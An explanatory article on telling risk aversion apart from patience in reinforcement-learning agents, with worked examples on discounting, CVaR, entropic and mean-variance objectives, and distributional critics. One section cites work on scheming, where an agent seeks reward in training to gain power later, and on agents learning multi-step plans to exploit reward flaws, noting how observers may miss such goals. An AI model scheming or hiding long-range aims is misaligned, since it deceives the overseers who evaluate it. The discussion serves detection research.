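# Telling risk aversion from deferred gratification in trained agents

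## Why a refused reward can mean caution or patience

Risk aversion and deferred gratification can both lead a decision-maker to turn down a reward. A risk-averse decision-maker passes up a large but uncertain reward for a smaller, safer one. One that defers gratification passes up a reward now because it values something that comes later. Both traits occur in artificial agents, programs that learn how to act from rewards, sometimes because developers train for them and sometimes as a by-product of training. An agent's choices are often the main evidence of which trait it has, but a single choice can fit both.

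### Agents, rewards and gambles

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from the results of its actions. At each step the agent observes its situation and picks an action, then receives a number, the reward, and observes the new situation. Developers decide what earns reward. For example, they might give a delivery robot 1 for each parcel it delivers and −3 for a flat battery. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to higher reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game of chess or one delivery round, and the task starts afresh after each episode.

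The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, each weighted for its delay. If r₀ is the reward the agent gets at once, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 8.6. With γ = 0.8 it counts as 5.1, and with γ = 0 it counts as 0. An agent with γ near 1 is patient.

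A gamble is an option with several possible payoffs, each with its own probability. A fair coin that pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails has an expected payoff of 50 and a spread (standard deviation) of 50. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected payoff alone, so its certainty equivalent for this coin is 50. A risk-averse agent has a lower certainty equivalent.

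How much lower depends on the training objective. A common cautious objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst outcomes are the smallest rewards or, when CVaR is applied to costs as in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the largest costs. At α = 0.5 the coin is worth 0 to such an agent, because every outcome in the worse half gives a reward of 0.

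### A coin flip now, or a sure 60 later

Suppose an agent can either flip that coin now, for 100 or 0, or collect a sure 60 three steps later, but not both. Nothing else in the episode earns reward. Three agents value the options as follows.

| Agent | Coin now | Sure 60 after three steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, γ = 0.95 | 50 | 60 × 0.857 = 51.4 | waits |
| Risk-neutral, γ = 0.8 | 50 | 60 × 0.512 = 30.7 | flips |
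| CVaR at level 0.5, γ = 0.8 | 0 | 60 × 0.512 = 30.7 | waits |

The risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.95 waits because the later reward is still worth slightly more than the coin after discounting. The CVaR agent discounts the future much more heavily, but it waits because it assigns the coin no value.

The refusal alone tells us little about the agent's caution or patience. Let c be the coin's certainty equivalent. The agent waits when 60γ³ is greater than c, which is one inequality with two unknowns. The discount factor γ must be above 0.941 if c is 50, above 0.794 if c is 30, and above 0.55 if c is 10. For the CVaR agent c is 0, so it waits at any γ above zero, even at γ = 0.1, where the delayed 60 is worth 0.06.

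In the coin-flip choice, the 60 is certain to arrive and γ only weights the delay. This matters because γ can also represent risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the probability that the episode continues at each step. A risk-neutral agent values the option the same under both readings, because a sure 60 with a weight of 0.512 and a 51.2% chance of 60 have the same expected value. For the CVaR agent, the option's value drops from 30.7 to 1.4 if the 60 arrives only 51.2% of the time, because nearly all of the worse half of outcomes then give no reward. The paper gives the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today because the promise might fail, so what looks like impatience can be caution.

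Caution also leads agents to wait in problems with several steps of planning. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, computed the best plan on a small grid with six targets at different distances. They arranged the payoffs so that spread did not rise steadily with distance, and fixed the discount factor γ at 0.8 for all agents. A risk-neutral agent heads for an even chance of 70 or 0, discounted over three steps. A strongly risk-averse agent heads for a sure 20, discounted over seven steps, even though this target's expected discounted value is 4.2 and the other's is 17.9.

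Risk aversion can look like patience or haste, depending on which option is riskier. In an investment task from the same paper, an agent could pay for one goal midway or save for another at the end. Waiting was riskier, so strong risk aversion led the agent to secure a goal at the first opportunity.

Even with no delay, one choice may not show how risk-averse an agent is. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a test item in which a language model chooses between two gambles. Option a pays $749 with probability 0.82 and otherwise nothing. Option b is worth far more on average, about $1,670 against $614, and has a smaller chance of paying nothing, 0.14 against 0.18, but it also has a 0.06 chance of paying only $10.50. A risk-neutral agent picks b, and so does an extremely risk-averse one, for which the chance of getting nothing outweighs almost everything else. A moderately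 risk-averse agent picks a, because it values $10.50 barely more than nothing, which makes the chance of a bad result 0.20 for b against 0.18 for a. Under exponential utility, where each extra dollar adds less than the one before, the certainty equivalents are about $171 for a and $164 for b at the moderate setting, and $17 and $18 at the extreme one.

### Two errors about how far ahead an agent looks

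Researchers often want to know how far into the future a trained agent's goals reach. They usually study what *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls intertemporal choice, a decision between options that differ in both reward and delay. The paper represents each option by those two numbers and estimates from many choices how strongly a model weights delay. This works when every reward is certain. If one option is a gamble and the analysis leaves out the spread of its possible rewards, the estimate of the agent's patience will also reflect its caution.

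This leads observers to credit a cautious agent with long-range aims it lacks. When the CVaR agent with γ = 0.8 refuses the coin, an observer who assumes it is risk-neutral will conclude that its γ is above 0.94. A rough measure of an agent's horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the total of all the weights it puts on present and future steps. By that measure, the observer estimates a horizon of at least 17 steps when the agent's horizon is 5. A developer who makes the same mistake may lower γ to curb the supposed long-range aims, but the agent will still refuse the coin.

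An agent can keep giving up present reward even when it is trained to give future reward no weight. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past actions. Cooperating lowered the current step's reward by half a point and raised the next step's by a full point. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the next step should not have mattered, so the agents should have defected every time. But in 3 of 5 runs with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

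The cause was a correlation between successive actions in the agent's experience. An agent that mostly repeats its last action cooperates mainly after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects mainly after defecting, which earns −1/2. Cooperation therefore looks about as good as defection, although it earns half a point less in any given situation. Risk aversion played no part, so the result doesn't show how often caution is mistaken for patience. It does show that even persistently giving up present reward is weak evidence that an agent cares about the future.

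The opposite error is to mistake a far-sighted agent for a risk-averse one. Developers who know they trained for caution can easily make this error, because a refusal looks like a result of that training. Suppose the agent is in fact risk-neutral with γ = 0.95. Then it isn't refusing the coin because of the spread, and it would also refuse a sure 50 now, because it turns down even safe rewards whenever something later is worth more.

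Some developers need to know when an agent refuses a reward out of patience. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents to weigh only the reward of the next action, so that they do not learn multi-step plans for exploiting flaws in the reward. If an agent trained this way gives up an immediate reward for a later one, that is a sign that the method has failed. Scheming is a still larger worry. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term for agents that seek high reward during training specifically in order to gain power later. Such an agent must have goals that extend beyond the episode, and an observer who attributes every refused reward to caution will miss one of the few outward signs of those goals.

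Correctly showing that an agent is patient falls far short of showing that it is scheming. Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training directly pressures a model to optimise, and warns against treating "wants reward on the episode" as "wants reward over all time". The sure 60 arrives within the episode, so an agent with γ = 0.95 that waits for it is doing what ordinary training reinforces, and its choice gives no evidence about whether it values anything after the episode ends.

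Missing real long-range aims probably has the worse possible outcome of the two errors, since an agent may stay in use with goals nobody has examined. But false alarms do more than waste effort. Someone who mistakes caution for a hidden agenda may train it away, and the caution may have been what kept the agent safe.

### Three explanations for the refusal

The CVaR agent values a gamble less when its outcomes are more spread out, and may do so even if it knows the odds perfectly. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) shows trained agents learning this in a task where delay was not the issue. In a simulated moon landing, landing on the right half of the ground added a random bonus that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either side, whereas an agent maximising CVaR at level 0.2 should go left. Of the methods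 the paper compares, only CVaR-VaR ended with the lander going left nearly every time. A cautious objective therefore does not guarantee cautious behaviour, so a developer cannot tell why an agent refused a reward just by looking up what it was meant to maximise.

An agent may instead value an option less because it has had little experience of it. This is a response to epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, which differs from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much one learns. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with an unfamiliar coin. Nobody can predict the next flip even if the coin is known to be fair, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, and a thousand flips would mostly resolve it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*,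 give a purer case of ignorance, which is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure as about a coin flip, but a dictionary removes the doubt.

Suppose the agent in the coin-flip choice is risk-neutral with γ = 0.8, but has rarely seen the coin and subtracts 20 from the value of any option it knows so poorly. It then values the coin at 30 and the later reward at 30.7, so it waits. Some methods for learning from fixed records make such deductions on purpose, which is called pessimism.

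A driving simulation in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows that aversion to risk and caution about the unknown are separable. Agents plan from a fixed set of recorded data and choose between a long, safe detour and a short route that is better on average but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. One agent maximises CVaR and treats its best estimate of the crash probability as the truth. It takes the short route when the data contain too few observations of the hazard, and the detour once the probability is well established. Another allows for its own ignorance by applying CVaR to a set of probabilities that fit the data, and it takes the detour throughout. The choice of route therefore distinguishes the two agents only when data are scarce.

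More experience does not always reduce unfamiliarity. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which all the training data come from one situation and the open question concerns another. A single observation from the second situation would answer the question, but no amount of further data from the first would help. An agent that always refuses the coin is in much the same position, since it learns nothing more about the coin however many episodes it runs.

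The remaining explanation is deferral in the proper sense, where the agent gives up reward now because it values an outcome it will get or bring about later. For the risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.95, that outcome is the 60. In other settings it could be a better position in the game or, in the case that worries Carlsmith, power after training ends.

These explanations can both be true. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.8, a mild form of caution, values the coin at 37.5, the average of its worst 80% of outcomes (all of the tails and three-fifths of the heads). If the agent also has γ = 0.9, the delayed 60 is worth 43.7 to it, so it waits. Without the caution, it would value the coin at 50 and flip. With the caution but γ = 0.8, it would value the delayed reward at only 30.7 and also flip. The agent refuses the coin only because it is both somewhat cautious and somewhat patient, so it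 would be wrong to attribute the refusal to one trait alone.

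## Working out what a risk measure on the return predicts

To work out how much of a refusal is due to caution and how much to patience, an observer needs to know what caution does by itself. That depends on how the developer wrote it into the training objective. Three objectives are common, and each applies a risk measure to G, the discounted return of a whole episode. A risk measure is a rule that turns the probability distribution of G into a single number, which the agent tries to maximise.

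### Three risk measures

Suppose the agent immediately flips a fair coin that pays 20 on heads and 0 on tails, and earns nothing else. Its return G is then either 20 or 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 10 each.

At level α = 0.8, CVaR averages the worst 80% of outcomes, so the coin is worth (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 20)/0.8 = 7.5. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise:

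CVaR(G) = the maximum over b of b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α

E is the expected value and b is a threshold. Only returns below the threshold incur a penalty, and the best b is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α. For the coin, the best b is 20 and the average shortfall is 10, which again gives 20 − 10/0.8 = 7.5. Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that CVaR equals the expected return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α approaches 0.

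Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility:

entropic risk(G) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)]

A larger β means stronger risk aversion. With β = 0.1, the expected value inside the logarithm is (1 + e^(−2))/2 = 0.568, so the coin is worth −10 × ln 0.568 = 5.66.

The third measure subtracts a multiple λ of the variance, which is the square of the spread, from the mean:

mean minus variance(G) = E[G] − λ Var(G)

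With λ = 0.1 the coin is worth 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows that for small β, entropic risk is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, which is the mean-variance measure with λ = β/2. For the coin with β = 0.1, this approximation gives 5 instead of 5.66.

Discounting multiplies all the payoffs of a delayed gamble by the same factor, which affects the three measures differently. Halving both payoffs of the coin gives the following values.

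| Risk measure | Coin paying 20 or 0 | Coin paying 10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 5.66 | 3.80 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 |

CVaR falls by half. Entropic risk falls by less than half, because the agent minds a small gamble less, relative to its size, than a large one. Mean minus variance goes up, so an agent maximizing it prefers the coin that never pays more and sometimes pays less. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) gives as a reason to call this criterion irrational that improving every outcome can lower the score if it also raises the variance. The formula agrees with a sensible utility function as long as no payoff is too far above the mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's derivation gives a limit of 1/(2λ), which is 5 in this example, and heads on the original coin exceeds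 it by paying 10 above the mean.

All of this concerns risk measured on the total. Measuring risk at every step gives different answers, as Rigter shows with an example about costs. Two successive events, each with two equally likely results, produce four equally likely total costs, the worst two being 2 and 4. The CVaR of the total cost at level 0.5 is the average of those two, 3. An agent that applies CVaR at each step assumes the bad result both times and gets 4.

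An agent may also apply CVaR afresh at each step, at the same level, to the remaining return. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives a two-stage problem in which such an agent plans one course at the start and switches to another halfway. Some agents that choose actions from learned return distributions work this way, and Moghimi and Ku point out that they optimise neither the risk of the total return nor the risk at each step.

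### Six targets at six distances

In Moghimi and colleagues' six-target grid, the agent starts in a corner and can move only up or right, so it cannot take a longer route to a target. Each target except the fourth has two equally likely payoffs. The last three columns of the table give each target's value with γ = 0.8, and bold marks the agent's choice.

| Target | Steps of discounting | Payoffs | Mean payoff | Risk-neutral | Entropic, β = 0.5 | Entropic, β = 1.5 |
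|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 or 0 | 20 | 16.00 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 or 0 | 35 | **17.92** | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 or 10 | 25 | 8.19 | **4.65** | 3.74 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 20 | 4.19 | 4.19 | **4.19** |
| 5 | 9 | 70 or 20 | 45 | 6.04 | 4.00 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 11 | 40 or 30 | 35 | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.88 |

As β rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1.5, the chosen payoff moves from step 3 to step 5 to step 7. An observer who saw only the delays would think the agent was becoming more patient, although γ never changes.

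The pattern follows from the entropic formula. When the two payoffs are far apart, the better one adds almost nothing to E[e^(−βG)], so the gamble's value is close to its worse payoff plus (ln 2)/β. With β = 0.5 the added term is 1.39, however large the better payoff is. Targets 1 and 2 can both pay 0, so both are worth about 1.39, and the difference between winning 40 and winning 70 no longer matters. Target 3 pays at least 10, which discounting reduces to 3.28, and adding 1.39 puts it above the sure 4.19 of target 4. With β = 1.5 the added term is only 0.46, and target 4 is worth more. By the same formula, the agent switches from target 2 to target 3 at a β of about 0.09, and from target 3 to target 4 at about 0.76.

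As α falls, a CVaR agent with γ = 0.8 moves through the same three targets. It picks target 2 when α is above 0.57, target 3 when α is between 0.55 and 0.57, and target 4 when α is below 0.55. At λ = 0.031, a mean-minus-variance agent instead favours target 1, the nearest, which is worth 32 or 0 after discounting, although target 2 is worth 35.8 or 0. No agent that prefers more reward to less would make that choice. Under mean minus variance, weak risk aversion can therefore lead the agent to choose a nearer payoff, and stronger aversion a more distant one.

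Moghimi and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). The risk-neutral agent then switches to a nearer target, number 1, but the two entropic agents switch to more distant ones, numbers 5 and 6. Hyperbolic weights fall by half in the first step and more slowly later on. Between steps 7 and 11 they fall by a third, whereas with γ = 0.8 they fall by 59%. The risk-neutral agent prefers the near gambles, so the steep early drop moves it to a nearer target. The cautious entropic agents choose among the distant, safer payoffs, where waiting a little longer now reduces a reward's weight by less.

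### Choices that patience alone cannot explain

Some of these choices rule out a purely patient, risk-neutral agent. Assume only that its discount weights are positive and never increase with time, as in exponential or hyperbolic discounting. Let d be the weight on a reward at step 3. Target 2 is then worth 35d to the agent. Target 3 has a mean payoff of 25 and comes later, so it is worth at most 25d, and target 4, with a mean of 20, is worth at most 20d. The agent therefore never picks target 3 or target 4. It never picks target 6 either, because target 5 arrives earlier and has a higher mean.

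An agent that chooses target 5 could be risk-neutral and patient, or mildly cautious and less patient. Target 5 has the highest mean on the grid, 45, and a risk-neutral agent will wait for it if 45γ⁹ is greater than 35γ³, which requires γ above 0.959. With γ = 0.95, a risk-neutral agent prefers target 2, but an agent maximising CVaR at level 0.85 prefers target 5, which it values at 25.6, compared with 24.7 for target 2.

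A menu is more informative if one option both pays sooner and has a higher mean, because an agent's willingness to wait cannot be the whole reason it turns that option down. The choice between a coin worth 50 on average and a sure 60 three steps later did not meet this condition, because the later payoff was larger. Lowering the 60 to 40 meets it. A risk-neutral agent would then take the coin at any γ, but the CVaR agent with γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5 would still wait, since it values the delayed 40 at 20.5 and the coin at 0.

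Ruling out patience as the sole explanation does not establish risk aversion, though. The argument assumes that the listed payoffs cover everything the agent stands to gain or lose, and that the agent has learned them correctly. An agent that has seldom reached target 2 may avoid it because it hasn't learned the payoff there. An agent that picks target 4 may be both patient and risk-averse.

### How discounting can reward delay

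On the grid, waiting longer leads to a different, safer payoff. But an agent that maximizes the mean minus the variance of its return may wait even when waiting only postpones the same gamble.

Suppose that the agent can take a gamble once, at any step it likes, and that the mean μ and spread σ of the payoff are the same at every step. If the agent takes the gamble at step t, discounting multiplies the payoff by γ^t. This shrinks the mean by γ^t but the variance by γ^(2t), because variance is measured in squared units. Writing x for γ^t, the plan is worth

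value = xμ − λx²σ²

Delay reduces the penalty faster than it reduces the reward. The slope of this expression in x is μ − 2λxσ², so the expression peaks at x = μ/(2λσ²), where the slope is zero. If this value of x is 1 or more, the agent should act at once.

With μ = σ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the best x is 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the agent comes closest to this by waiting seven steps.

| Step at which the agent acts | γ^t | Discounted mean | Variance penalty | Value |
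|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

This can happen even when the gamble is attractive. With λ = 0.06, taking it immediately is worth 4, but taking it two steps later is worth 4.16, so the agent still waits.

This waiting comes from impatience, though it can easily be mistaken for patience. The best wait is three steps with γ = 0.8 and 69 steps with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, delay changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to wait. A risk-neutral agent with γ below 1 never delays a gamble with a positive mean if it gains nothing by waiting, because delay can only reduce xμ. Patience is therefore a poor explanation when an agent delays a gamble that stays the same.

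An agent that keeps measuring its return from the start of the episode carries out its plan and acts at step 7. An agent that restarts the calculation at every step, treating the present as step 0, always finds that the best moment is seven steps away, so it postpones for ever and collects nothing. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) calls an agent naive if it keeps solving its problem afresh in this way, and includes mean minus variance among the criteria that can make its plans inconsistent. Non-exponential discounting can cause the same behaviour. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who discounts this way and so always plans to quit later but never does.

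A deadline changes the outcome for the naive agent if the gamble is worth something to it now. With λ = 0.06, it waits until the last permitted step and then acts, because 4 is better than 0. With λ = 0.1, it is indifferent even at the last step.

If the gamble is the coin paying 20 or 0, the result depends entirely on the peculiarities of mean minus variance. An entropic agent with β = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 0.1 in the approximation above, values that coin at 3.37 now and 2.78 after seven steps, so it flips at once. Delay shrinks the payoff of 20 and leaves the payoff of 0 unchanged. The agent behaves differently if the payoff follows a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, which makes it negative about 16% of the time. Entropic risk with β = 0.2 then equals mean minus variance with λ = 0.1 exactly, and the agent waits seven steps because discounting shrinks the possible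 losses as well as the gains.

CVaR also responds to losses, but more abruptly. Consider a gamble that gives a reward of 20 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 15, so a risk-neutral agent takes it immediately. At α = 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the worst 20% of outcomes, which are half losses and half wins, so it is −5. CVaR scales with the rewards, so discounting makes it −5γ^t if the agent takes the gamble at step t. With γ = 0.9 this is −2.4 after seven steps and −0.6 after twenty. Since it never rises above 0, an agent that maximizes CVaR will always decline the gamble if it can, and will otherwise wait until the last possible step to take it.

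At α = 0.5, the same gamble has a CVaR of +10, and an agent maximizing CVaR at that level takes it at once because delay would only reduce its value. For a single unchanging gamble, with all other rewards certain, CVaR therefore predicts either immediate acceptance or the longest possible delay. An agent that chooses to wait an intermediate number of steps is more likely to have a variance penalty or an entropic objective.

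### Caution that fades during an episode

Discounting can also make a cautious agent bolder as an episode goes on. Under entropic risk, a gamble X at step t has the value

entropic risk with β of (γ^t X) = γ^t × entropic risk with βγ^t of (X)

The factor in front affects all options at step t equally, so it does not change which one the agent prefers. The coefficient inside makes the agent judge a gamble at step t as if its risk aversion were βγ^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

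In *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) work through a case with β = 1 and γ = 0.95. Every second step the agent enters a lottery with a prize of 7, which arrives one step later if the agent wins. It can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and accept a 20% chance. A risk-neutral agent pays every time. The entropic agent's best plan is to take the sure 1 in the first four lotteries and pay in every later one. In the first lottery, taking the 1 is worth 1.22 and paying is worth 0.60. By the fifth, paying is worth slightly more, 0.90 against 0.88, because the effective coefficient has fallen from 1 to 0.66.

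The agent follows the same objective throughout, but the effect a prize can still have on the discounted total changes. To an observer, the agent's behavior could look like saving, because it collects small sure amounts and then starts to spend them on better odds. However, the lotteries are independent, and nothing the agent collects early improves its chances or choices later.

The change can come very early. In an example from Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the agent chooses between two gambles at every second step. The cautious one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise, for a mean of 1.4. The risky one gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, for a mean of 2. The agent's best plan is to take the cautious gamble once and the risky one every time after that.

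An agent that restarts the calculation at each step would never make the switch. In the lotteries of Bäuerle and colleagues, it would treat every lottery as the first and take the sure 1. Measured from the start of the episode, that policy has an entropic value of 15.6, compared with 21.4 for paying every time and 22.8 for the best plan. Whether an agent's caution fades is therefore evidence about how it plans as well as about its risk measure.

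Moghimi and colleagues prove that the fading occurs for any utility function that always increases and has no sharp bends, provided that rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. Late in an episode, the remaining rewards can shift the discounted return only slightly. Over such a small range, the utility curve is almost a straight line, and an agent with a straight-line utility is risk-neutral.

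CVaR has a sharp bend at the threshold b, so the result does not cover it. If the agent has already earned more than b and no later loss can take it back below, extra reward adds nothing to its objective. Moghimi and colleagues point out that it then becomes indifferent among all options that keep it above the threshold, so whether it accepts or refuses a gamble among them is not evidence of how cautious it is. An agent that can no longer reach b is on the straight part of the utility function below the bend, so it maximises the mean. A CVaR agent's late choices can therefore depend on its luck so far. Giving the mean a small weight in the objective removes the indifference, and if rewards are positive, the agent eventually becomes risk-neutral.

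The agent can also be indifferent at the start. With hyperbolic discounting, an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 on the six-target grid values targets 4 and 6 at exactly 2.5 each. Its choice between them is therefore not evidence about its patience, even though one payoff arrives four steps after the other.

### When caution leads to haste

In most of these examples, risk aversion makes the agent wait, because the later option is safer or because discounting shrinks a loss. In the investment task of Moghimi and colleagues, waiting adds risk, so risk aversion makes the agent less willing to wait.

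The agent starts with wealth of 100 and invests it over ten periods, choosing one of 15 portfolios each period. The safest has an expected return of 5.3% per period and a spread of 3.7%, and the most aggressive has 8.9% and 19.5%. Halfway through, the agent can spend 100 on an early goal worth 1,000 units of reward. At the end, it can spend 150 on a late goal worth 2,000. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so the agent has no preference for early rewards as such.

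The trained risk-neutral agent took the early goal in 24% of episodes, although it could have taken it in 86%. It reached the late goal in 77%. The agent trained to maximise CVaR at level 0.1 took the early goal in 99% of episodes and reached the late goal in 1%. Its average total reward was 1,007, against 1,782 for the risk-neutral agent.

The portfolio figures suggest why. An agent that always holds the safest portfolio will almost certainly have 100 at the halfway point, but it will fall short of 150 at the end about a fifth of the time. If it skips the early goal, the worst tenth of its outcomes are all failures, so the plan's CVaR at level 0.1 is zero.

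Changing the discounting had a much smaller effect. With mild hyperbolic discounting, the risk-neutral agent took the early goal in 28% of the ten-period episodes. When Moghimi and colleagues lengthened the task to 30 periods, the same discounting raised the share from 23% to 44%, still far below the 89% that the CVaR agent reached without discounting.

An observer who ignored risk would conclude that the CVaR agent strongly prefers early rewards, although it does not discount at all. Suppose that at the halfway point, waiting means giving up the early goal for a four-in-five chance of the late one. A risk-neutral agent would take the early goal only if 0.8 × 2,000 × γ⁵ were less than 1,000, so an observer who saw the CVaR agent do so would infer that γ was below 0.91.

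## Checking a distributional critic

Many cautious agents contain a distributional critic, a learned model that predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action. A tester with access to the agent's internals can keep those predictions fixed, change only the rule that uses them to choose an action, and see whether the agent now takes the reward it refused.

### How the critic learns

A common type of critic stores quantiles, points that divide a distribution into equal shares. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, used 100 for each action, but five are enough to show the method. These five are at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each represents a fifth of the outcomes. The agent's return falls below the first quantile one time in ten, and the third quantile is the median.

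The critic learns from single steps of experience, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward r and the next situation. For each step, the training program does the following.

1. It picks an action for the next situation, using the agent's choice rule.
2. It takes the critic's quantiles for that action, multiplies them by γ and adds r. The results are the targets.
3. It moves the quantiles of the original action towards the targets. The quantile at level 0.1 moves up with weight 0.1 for each target above it and down with weight 0.9 for each target below it, so it settles where a tenth of the targets lie below.

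This is the distributional Bellman update. Suppose waiting earns nothing now and leads to a situation where the chosen action has quantiles 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34. With γ = 0.9, the targets for waiting are 23.4, 25.2, 27, 28.8 and 30.6.

Neither the second nor the third step favours safe actions. If the choice rule picks the action with the highest mean, the agent is risk-neutral, however detailed its predictions of bad outcomes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, prove that under this rule, repeated updates from any starting point bring the predicted means to those of the best risk-neutral policy. The agent becomes cautious when the rule gives extra weight to the low quantiles. For example, averaging the lowest two of five quantiles gives CVaR at level 0.4.

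### Swapping the choice rule

Suppose the agent can take a risky reward now or wait, and the critic predicts these returns.

| Action | Quantiles | Mean | Average of lowest two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the reward now | −10, 10, 40, 70, 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Wait | 23.4, 25.2, 27, 28.8, 30.6 | 27 | 24.3 |

An agent that chooses by the lowest two quantiles refuses the reward and waits. When the tester makes it choose by the mean instead, it takes the reward. The quantiles already include the discounting, which is the same under both rules, so the refusal came from the weight on bad outcomes. If every quantile for waiting were 20 higher, the mean for waiting would be 47 and the agent would refuse under either rule. The refusal could then be explained without caution, though the agent might still be cautious.

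The tester can also relax the rule gradually. Averaging the lowest three quantiles gives 13.3 for taking the reward and 25.2 for waiting. Averaging the lowest four gives 27.5 for taking it and 26.1 for waiting. The preferred action switches from waiting to taking the reward somewhere between α = 0.6 and α = 0.8, so fairly mild caution would have been enough to cause the refusal.

In some agents, a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions, so there is no explicit rule to swap. Training pushes the actor towards actions for which the critic predicts high returns in the lower tail. For these agents, the tester can read the mean predicted returns of the taken and refused actions from the critic, without running the agent.

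### Caution built into the predictions

This check is limited because training also uses the choice rule, in the first step of every update. The critic therefore predicts what will happen if the agent keeps choosing cautiously.

Suppose that after waiting, the agent could also choose a gamble with quantiles −20, 20, 60, 100 and 140. Its mean is 60, but its lowest two quantiles average 0, so the cautious agent picks the safe action and the critic learns a mean of 27 for waiting. An agent trained throughout on the mean would pick the gamble. Waiting would be worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to that agent, more than the 40 available now, so it would also refuse the reward. The swap correctly shows that the cautious agent refused out of caution, but it doesn't show that a risk-neutral agent with the same γ would accept.

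The swap can also fail to detect caution. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent chooses between a certain loss of 5 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. If it maximises CVaR at level 0.1, it takes the certain loss. Suppose the agent reaches this choice only by accepting a reward of 5, while refusing the reward brings a certain 20 later, with no discounting. The critic predicts 5 − 5 = 0 for accepting, in every quantile, so the agent refuses under the mean rule too. A tester might attribute this to patience, but the gamble has a mean of 89, so accepting would be worth 94 to a risk-neutral agent.

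To remove the built-in caution, the tester can copy the critic and keep training the copy with the mean as the choice rule. If every situation and action is updated exactly, each round multiplies the largest error in the predicted means by at most γ, so fifty rounds at γ = 0.9 leave at most about 0.5% of the original error. This bound isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained on limited experience, and a cautious agent will have little experience of the gambles it avoids. Still, if the agent refuses after the swap but accepts after retraining, caution about later choices is a likely reason for the refusal.

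### Choosing the best CVaR afresh at each step

Knowing that an agent uses a cautious rule is not enough to tell how cautious it is over a whole episode. In the full version of Zhou and colleagues' example, the agent faces the same choice twice. It pays both times and always ends with −10. If it gambled both times, it would get 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. Gambling both times has a CVaR of 79 at level 0.1 (the paper's table prints 7.9, apparently a misplaced decimal point).

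Early distributional agents commonly used this rule. Lim and Malik proved in 2022 that it can fail to optimise either whole-episode or step-by-step CVaR, and their counterexamples can be turned into a coin game. The agent flips a fair coin. Heads pays 100 and ends the game. After tails, the agent can take a sure 5 or flip again for 100 or 0. There is no discounting, and the CVaR level α is 0.4.

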